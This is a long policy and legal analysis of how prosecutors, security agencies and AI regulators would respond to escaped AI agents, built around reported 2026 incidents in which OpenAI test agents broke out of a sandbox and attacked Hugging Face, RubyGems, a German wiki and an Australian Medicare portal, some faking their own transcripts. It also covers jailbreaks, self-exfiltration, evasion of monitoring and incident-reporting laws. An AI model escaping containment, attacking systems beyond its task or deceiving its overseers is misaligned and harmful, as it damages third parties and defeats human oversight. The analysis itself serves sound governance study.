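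Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without slowing anything down. Before copying itself to a machine, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he programmed the worm to ignore every seventh "yes" and copy itself anyway. He badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same machine. A machine that answered "yes" 700 times would receive about 100 extra copies. Many machines crashed or froze. The cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

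When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

A jury convicted Morris, and he appealed on two grounds. The first was that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage, not just to get into the computers. The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. The judges concluded that prosecutors only had to prove that Morris intended the access, so it didn't matter that he had misjudged how fast the worm would spread.

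Morris also argued that he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and had at most exceeded that permission. The judges disagreed because he had used flaws in the email program and the user-lookup program to get into machines where he had no account, rather than using the programs to send mail or look anyone up. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

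Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which the Ninth Circuit also rejected the argument that prosecutors must prove intent to cause damage.

After the OpenAI incident, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging the company and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which he called another experiment that escaped the lab. Morris, however, released his worm on purpose, from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. He designed it to break into other people's machines, though not as many times as it did.

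A developer testing agents in a sandbox intends them to attack only machines it has permission to attack. Under *Morris*, the decisive question is whether the developer intended the access, and if the agents escape, it did not. The judges quoted a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The decision therefore helps a careless developer more than it helps a prosecutor.

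Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They suggest using the offence of recklessly causing damage, since OpenAI ran a very capable model with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside world. That could well be reckless, but recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have to show that somebody intended the access. They also cite a 2021 civil case in which a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche had chosen to send the update to the cars.

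*Morris* would fit an outbreak that somebody started on purpose. If a hobbyist downloaded an open-weight model and told it to spread to as many computers as possible, they could not argue in defence that the agents spread further or did more harm than expected.

Some people fall between the hobbyist and the careful developer because they avoid finding out what their agents do. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to the doctrine of willful blindness, under which a court can treat someone as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that turned off its monitoring so that nobody would see the agents' methods would risk being treated this way. The law firm thinks ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could also make a charge easier to prove.

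The UK may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that could cause serious cyber harm.

### Taking down a botnet

Police can disrupt an attack while the question of blame is still open. They have the most practice with botnets.

Investigators need to know which computers are infected and where their commands come from. They can run a captured copy of the malware on an isolated machine and watch what it contacts. A court can also let them record the addresses that connect to a suspected command server, though not the content of the messages. Those addresses help identify the victims.

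Investigators generally need a warrant to search a computer remotely or delete software from it. Until 2016, they usually had to apply in the federal district where the computer was located. There are 94 districts, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* describes applying in all of them at once as impractical, if not impossible.

An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which took effect in December 2016, lets one judge authorize remote searches across the country. It applies to investigations under section (a)(5) of the CFAA, which covers damage to computers, when the damaged computers are in at least five districts. Investigators must still show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime or something used to commit one. They normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant.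 They must also make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, for instance through the FBI's website or internet providers, though a court can allow a delay.

**Seizing servers and domains.** Once they have the orders, investigators can take over command servers and the web addresses that infected machines contact. Prosecutors can also ask a civil court to order the companies that manage domain names to block or redirect an address. They did this in 2014 against Gameover Zeus, a botnet that had stolen over $100 million from American victims alone.

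Infected machines repeatedly check for instructions, so investigators redirect their requests to a server that sends none, known as a sinkhole. The Gameover Zeus operation freed hundreds of thousands of computers this way.

Someone has to remove the malware from infected machines and fix the weakness that let it in. The owner often does both after a warning, but a warrant can allow the FBI to delete the malware remotely.

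The steps vary with the design of the botnet. Cyclops Blink, which US prosecutors attributed to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, consisted of thousands of infected network devices, a small number of which passed orders to the rest. In 2022 the FBI used a warrant to copy and remove the malware on these controlling devices and block remote access to them. This cut the GRU off from the whole botnet without the FBI touching the other devices.

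Kelihos, a criminal botnet, had tens of thousands of infected computers and sent hundreds of millions of spam emails. The infected machines passed orders to one another, so the botnet had no separate controllers. In 2017 the FBI fed false routing information into the network, which made the machines communicate only with the FBI's sinkhole server. Spanish police arrested the Russian operator, Peter Levashov, the same month.

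### Using the same methods on AI agents

Agents that depend on a closed model are the simplest case, because investigators need only persuade the developer to cut off access or obtain an order requiring it. The table covers the harder case, in which agents run copies of a model on hijacked or rented machines.

| Step | What could work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network | Capable models need powerful chips, so cloud companies' usage and payment records may reveal copies | Agents may use different tools on each machine, with no common signature to search for |
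| Getting court orders | One judge can authorize searches of hijacked computers across the US | The 2016 amendment does not cover rented servers that nobody has damaged, and computers abroad may require help from other governments |
| Seizing servers and domains | Investigators can take over a shared message board, file store or staging server | The agents can carry on separately and set up a new one |
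| Redirecting traffic | A sinkhole can cut agents off from each other | An agent may notice that the server is useless and look for another route |
| Cleaning the machines | Deleting the model and the agent's software stops that copy | A surviving copy may return through a different weakness |

Seizing command servers and redirecting traffic both work best when infected machines can't do much without orders. The machines in the Kelihos botnet had no central server, but they still accepted whatever routing information they received. AI agents can make their own plans, so losing contact with each other might only slow them down.

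Agents may still create central points for convenience. In Hugging Face's account of the July attack, which Schneier quotes, the intruder used a hijacked third-party code-testing service as its base for the whole campaign. Seizing that base would have disrupted the attack and given investigators valuable logs. Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from logs it recovered there.

Speed is another problem. The Justice Department says operations against botnets often take months or more to plan, while Hugging Face recovered evidence of about 17,600 actions in less than five days. A map of the network could be out of date before a judge read the application. Prosecutors could draft applications and agreements with cloud companies, but they could not know in advance which machines to list.

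The intent requirement also affects these warrants. The nationwide power in Rule 41 applies only to investigations of crimes under section (a)(5), all of which require a person with a guilty state of mind. Early in an outbreak this would probably not matter, since investigators could reasonably suspect a human attacker. If they later established that nobody had intended the access, a judge might question whether there was still a crime to investigate. No court appears to have faced this question. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing such warrants whenever software is spreading without authorization, even if no one has committed a crime.

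### What a criminal case asks and what it can find out

Prosecutors need to establish who launched the agents, what that person knew and what losses followed. They also have reason to ask who profited, because a profit motive raises the maximum sentence for obtaining information from one year to five. These questions suit an outbreak that a criminal started. If a developer's test went wrong, prosecutors could conclude that nobody committed a crime without explaining much about why the agents attacked.

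Much of that explanation may lie in the developer's choices about training and testing. The campaign group Public Citizen argued in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made" while developing and evaluating its system. A prosecutor has no duty to examine those decisions unless they help prove a charge. In the Morris case, the one-in-seven error explained most of the harm but made no difference to the verdict.

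The remedies mostly address past conduct. A court can impose prison, probation or a fine, and must order a convicted defendant to forfeit property used in the crime. Read literally, the forfeiture rule could cover a developer's servers, though nobody has tested this. Prosecutors can also change how a company works, but only if they can credibly threaten a conviction. They often settle corporate cases with an agreement that requires new controls and sometimes an outside monitor, and such an agreement could cover sandboxes and testing.

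Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but the act bars suits over negligent software design, and a developer would surely rely on that. State law may offer victims more. In September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over alleged violations of California's anti-hacking law. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint cites a state law that stops companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own. The group is seeking a court order against further unauthorized access, not damages.

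The main argument for a criminal investigation is that it can compel evidence. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring federal charges, can demand training records, internal messages and testimony under oath. With a warrant, the FBI can seize logs before anyone deletes them. CAISI and UK AISI can do none of this. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, believe that everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident had done so with the company's consent. They want a new federal body with technical expertise and the power to compel documents and testimony.

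Prosecutors may also have good reason to collect the evidence that safety researchers want. Kajunju's argument requires them to show that a developer knew its agents were likely to break out, and for that they would need the full history of earlier tests and warnings. A criminal investigation of a developer could therefore examine training and testing closely, while an investigation of an unknown hacker would probably ignore them. State attorneys general are already asking OpenAI for similar records, mostly without relying on criminal law.

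A criminal investigation may keep evidence from the people who could use it to prevent another outbreak. Prosecutors generally need a court's permission or a specific legal exception to share grand jury material. Employees who fear prosecution can refuse to testify against themselves, and a company's lawyers may tell everyone else to say as little as possible. If prosecutors decide not to bring charges, they usually publish nothing, so CAISI might never learn what the FBI found.

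## National security: the search for an adversary

If officials suspect that a foreign state is behind an outbreak, intelligence and defence agencies take a larger part in the response. Prosecutors need evidence they can show a jury, but intelligence agencies only have to convince the president and other senior officials, so much of their evidence can stay classified. The government can also impose sanctions, restrict exports or attack the adversary's computers in return, although most of these measures can only be used if there is an adversary.

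### Tracing an attack to a government

If hackers working for a foreign government had once used the same rented server as the accounting firm's intruder, the FBI would probably ask the NSA for help. The NSA could search for mentions of the firm in foreign communications it had already intercepted.

To attribute an attack to a state, analysts have to work out which machines carried it out, who was operating them and who gave the orders. In an outbreak, they could identify the machines but get no further, because nobody is operating them. They might mistake the attack for the work of skilled spies, who try to leave no trace of who they are.

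### A campaign with a state behind it

The Chinese spying campaign of 2025 fits this approach well. Anthropic noticed it in September and disclosed it in November. By the company's account, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. People chose the targets and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security firm. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and its operators stepped in only at a few important decisions. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group, but published little of its evidence.

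Anthropic closed the group's accounts, but the group could move to another company's model or to an open-weight one. Intelligence agencies could watch for the group's next campaign and warn likely targets, while diplomats put pressure on Beijing. The campaign happened because a state wanted information, so changing what that state is willing to risk might prevent another one.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a similar case from the summer of 2026, in which Taiwan reported a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack and suspected groups linked to China. According to Dream, an Israeli AI company, the attackers' agents ran on open-source software, searched government systems, copied data and then moved on to the government's IT suppliers.

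These remedies would do much less about agents that had escaped from a developer's test. Sanctions freeze the assets of a named person or organisation, and escaped agents have no sponsor to name. Threatening a government with retaliation would not stop the agents, because no government would be directing them. The agents' choice of target could also mislead analysts. A foreign spy might well want the AI models stored at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents seem to have broken in to learn how a test was scored.

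Counter-operations could still help, because they act on machines. In 2020, according to press reports, Cyber Command temporarily disrupted Trickbot, a criminal botnet, by sending infected computers false settings that cut them off from their operators. The command could try something similar against agents on servers abroad, but this would have the same limits as a police sinkhole.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

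In 2026 the US government gave its security agencies a larger role in overseeing AI, mainly through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls putting an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI a significant choice.

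The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The repairs could make an outbreak less damaging by leaving agents fewer ways into other computers. But the order mentions AI agents only in its section on criminals, and it does not mention loss of control or give any agency the job of responding to it.

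### What officials did

Officials went further than the order in several ways.

**CAISI's publications.** On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. The order does not require such a pause. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

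CAISI still published some evaluations. NIST (2026) released its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna also pointed out that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days.

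**Export controls.** On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

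The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that it was about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company argued that the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The consultancy RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) cites reports that Amazon had told the administration about the jailbreak and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5.

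The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but had never used one so broadly.

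The executive order had given Commerce only a consulting role in testing, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the department acted before the testing process could have been in place. Commerce had a legal power it could use the same day, which supports the view that powers matter more than names. But because export law governs who receives a technology, the directive barred only foreigners, even though an American could have used the jailbreak just as easily.

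This would make export controls an awkward tool against an outbreak. A directive like the one in June would have left OpenAI's American staff free to keep running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Export controls might fit better if agents copied a model's weights to a server abroad, although nobody would have decided to export them.

On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat such requests as truly voluntary. That seems a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI, even though the order rules out licensing.

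The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was complete, but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). People briefed on the document told Axios that it covers only closed models with advanced capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition (*Scoop*, 2026). Various officials, rather than a single agency, take part in the review.

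Axios later reported that the framework has no process for companies to disclose publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm. The July break-in was such an incident. Axios also reported that companies at the August briefing could not photograph or scan the document, so they are partly relying on memory.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One exemption it claimed for the framework covers classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's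 comment in August.

### The RAND exercise

An exercise at RAND gives some idea of how security officials might handle an outbreak. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 participants. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The participants played the heads of departments and agencies on the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

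In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, a briefing confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

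The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Preferably a member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

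The players saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

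In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. All thought they would need to work with China, and that a back channel for such a crisis should be set up beforehand. They also wanted a quick way to trace the agents' origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

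The exercise resembles the test proposed earlier, in which officials rename an event partway through. The players changed course as soon as they heard the new explanation, which suggests that officials can abandon their first label for an event. But the briefer told them the answer, whereas in a real outbreak the evidence would arrive in pieces and agencies might disagree about it. The second turn also followed a fixed script, so the players did not have to deal with the consequences of their first decisions. A government that had spent the week preparing for war with China would find it much harder to change direction.

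### Blaming the wrong country

The players at least knew that they were uncertain. Officials could also be confident and wrong, and agents could easily leave misleading clues.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to make available for anyone to download. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying (CAISI, 2026). The network had no active defenders, so real targets would often be harder to attack. Still, an American hobbyist could use such a model to start an outbreak, and victims would find traces of Chinese software on their computers.

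Analysts' experience could reinforce the mistake. Suppose they believe, based on past cases, that governments are behind 95 per cent of attacks this skilful. They then discover that the intruder used a Chinese model. If runaway agents and foreign spies are equally likely to use that model, the analysts should remain 95 per cent sure that a government is responsible. In an outbreak they would be wrong even though they had reasoned correctly. The 95 per cent figure should fall as outbreaks become more common, but agencies may be slow to adjust it.

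An innocent government could not easily clear itself, because a guilty one would also deny responsibility. If the United States then disrupted the innocent government's networks, that government would see an unprovoked attack and might retaliate. Meanwhile, the agents would keep spreading in both countries.

The same thing could happen in reverse if the United States lost control of its own cyber agents, a danger that Just Security warns about. Its article focuses on a presidential memorandum from summer 2026 that orders the creation of a programme in which private companies, under federal control, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Under the memorandum, officials should treat a group as a permissible target unless intelligence agencies can clearly connect it to a foreign government. If officials mistook an outbreak for the work of such a group, a lack of evidence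 linking it to a government would make a counter-attack easier to approve. The memorandum does prohibit operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people or could amount to an armed attack.

To help distinguish an outbreak from a state operation, investigators could check whether anyone had used the stolen data, whether the suspected country was also under attack, and whether the agents' logs contained instructions from a person. Before accusing another government, officials could also ask the major AI developers to search their records for matching activity. This would take little effort and might have identified OpenAI's agents sooner, but it would not help with an open-weight model running on somebody else's computers.

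### Speed, reach and secrecy

National security agencies can act very quickly, which is an advantage when a population of agents may be growing by the hour. Anthropic announced that it was disabling its models on the same day it received the directive, while the FBI often needs months to prepare an operation against a botnet. But the directive worked because one American company controlled both models.

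These agencies can also gather intelligence and operate abroad. Cyber Command can reach servers in countries that would ignore an American warrant, though entering those networks risks escalation. Foreign intelligence could also prevent a mistaken accusation. If the NSA intercepted messages showing that Chinese officials were struggling with the same AI agents, it would have strong evidence that Beijing had not sent them.

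The agencies know much less about what happens inside American companies. The RAND players recognised that the government would need the owners of affected networks to share information about the agents' behaviour. Companies may be less willing to share this information if they cannot find out how the government will use it.

There is a good argument for keeping some details of an outbreak secret, such as unpatched software flaws, ways around a model's safeguards, or methods that other attackers could copy. But agencies can often remove these details and publish the rest. The assessment of Kimi K3 gives the model's scores and describes the simulated attack without including working exploits. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre regularly publishes warnings and advice, even though it is part of GCHQ.

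Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials are acting for good reasons. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the department could use the company's models, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models four months later, some observers wondered whether the dispute had played a part. The Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration denied this, but outsiders could not check because the evidence was secret.

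The focus on foreign adversaries may be a bigger drawback. Agencies that spend most of their time tracking foreign governments are likely to keep looking for one, and the government has more to gain politically from blaming a rival state than from blaming an American company. Both evaluations that CAISI published in July covered Chinese models, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were American. This is weak evidence of a bias, since CAISI had also evaluated Chinese models before the order, and security agencies would naturally worry most about models they cannot examine by agreement with the developer.

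The testing process is also a poor way to learn about developers' own mistakes. The order has the NSA measure what a model can do, but knowing how well a model can hack is little help in judging whether its developer can contain it. To judge that, the NSA would need to inspect the developer's sandboxes, monitoring and records of earlier escapes. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models close to release instead of early versions. One of the models behind the July break-in was a prototype OpenAI meant to use only internally, so the NSA might never have tested it.

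## AI regulation: reporting duties, safety institutes and the search for a design failure

An AI regulator handling an outbreak would start by asking the developer how it trained the agents, why its containment failed and whether anyone was watching. But regulators mostly hear of such incidents from developers, so what they learn depends largely on what the law makes developers report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains these duties as a guard against dangers that a regulator doesn't know exist. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have a reporting duty, but it is doubtful whether any of them covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

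### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the other two take effect at the start of 2027, so only California's duty could have applied in July.

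| Type of incident | Harm required | Did the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about, such as a cyberattack by an AI acting alone | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No, because the damage was far too small |
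| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

Under the first three categories, an outbreak could spread through thousands of computers for weeks without becoming reportable, as long as it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage.

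The deception category is the only one that might have applied in July. Among other conditions, it requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote their article, there was no public evidence that OpenAI's agents had hidden what they were doing, and the agents might just have been trying every available way to finish the task. Later evidence makes deception more plausible, since some agents faked their own transcripts, according to LawAI.

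The deception must also happen outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well the agents could hack assigned targets, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the break-in arguably met this condition.

The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the break-in a long way from mass injury or damage on the scale the laws describe, and Covino and colleagues also think it probably fell below the states' thresholds. A regulator could reasonably reply that hundreds of agents working together against their developer's controls might well precede a catastrophe. Either way, a developer would need to know how dangerous an incident was before deciding whether to report it, even though much of the purpose of a report is to find that out.

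SB 53 is also limited to incidents involving a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI notes that whether the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in exceeded that threshold cannot be determined from public data. As training becomes more efficient, more models with dangerous abilities are likely to fall below it.

A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The police might therefore hear of the most dangerous outbreaks before any AI official does. New York will give developers 72 hours to tell the state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Developers in Illinois will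 also report to a state agency.

The reports can be very short. In California, a developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover only the assessments a developer chose to carry out, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report.

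The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but not to other developers whose sandboxes might have the same weakness. The public gets only an annual summary. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a definition that would cover incidents like the July break-in.

### The EU's duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. Article 55 does not specify a number of days. Fortune (2026) mentions deadlines of up to 15 days in general and two days for the most severe incidents,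 but these come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed.

The act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which leaves a gap for models. In the act's terms, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a particular set-up that uses a model. Lawmakers first wrote the act for systems with a specific purpose, and they did not adapt the definition when they added rules for models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

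An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results. LawAI's analysis suggests that the July break-in led to none of them:

- **Death or serious harm to someone's health.** Nobody was hurt.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Hugging Face does not currently count as critical infrastructure in EU law.
- **A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.** Nothing public points to a serious enough breach.
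- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did no physical damage.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines under which "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" also count as serious incidents. Its examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights.

This wording could refer only to attacks on a model, such as a hacker stealing it. LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by a model, because the guidelines mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to another computer. The Code of Practice supports this reading, since it requires companies to report when their model's involvement leads, even indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only body that enforces these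 rules. LawAI's reading also fits the duty's purpose better, since it would be strange if a developer had to tell the AI Office that someone had stolen its model but not that the model had broken into another company.

An AI failure thus became reportable to the AI regulator in Brussels largely because it was also a cyber incident. In Washington, by contrast, calling an event a cyberattack tends to send it to the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies.

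The Commission's reading would be less useful if agents escaped control without attacking anyone. Suppose a developer's research agents spent months on a hidden project of their own, using spare time on the company's computers. The developer would have lost control of them, but it could argue that it had nothing to report because there was no injury, damage or breach. LawAI thinks the act could already cover loss of control if courts read it in light of its purpose, and wants the AI Office to say so clearly.

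### Models that are not on the market

The AI Act also might not cover internal models. It mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The model that carried out most of the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concluded in August that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty for this reason. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But according to MLex (2026), it is unclear how that applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

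LawAI argues that the whole incident could still be reportable because GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part in the attack. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face, and the duty covers models that contribute indirectly. Any useful report would have to describe the internal model too. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the duty depend on which models OpenAI happened to be testing that week. If the internal model had acted alone, the same attack might not have been reportable.

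The Commission seems to be taking a broad view of its powers. By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

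In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it opens the investigations, the companies will surely rely on the research exemption, and a court may have to decide how much the exemption covers.

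### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. It did not file a formal report about an attack two months earlier on RubyGems, the public registry where Ruby programmers share code packages.

RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The incident looked like a crime, and Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described it as a malicious attack on the registry's engineers, using packages with code to steal data from their systems.

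In September, independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. They said the agents had flooded the RubyGems registry with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, which programs use to log in to online services (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

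A week after the researchers published their findings, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which would fit its description of the agents' tasks as harmless. OpenAI may also have been unaware in May of what its agents had done, but that would not explain the lack of a report after the researchers published.

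Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki they were using as a message board. According to Fortune, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

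In the third case, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. On 19 June, one of its internal agents broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

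Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing billions of past runs |
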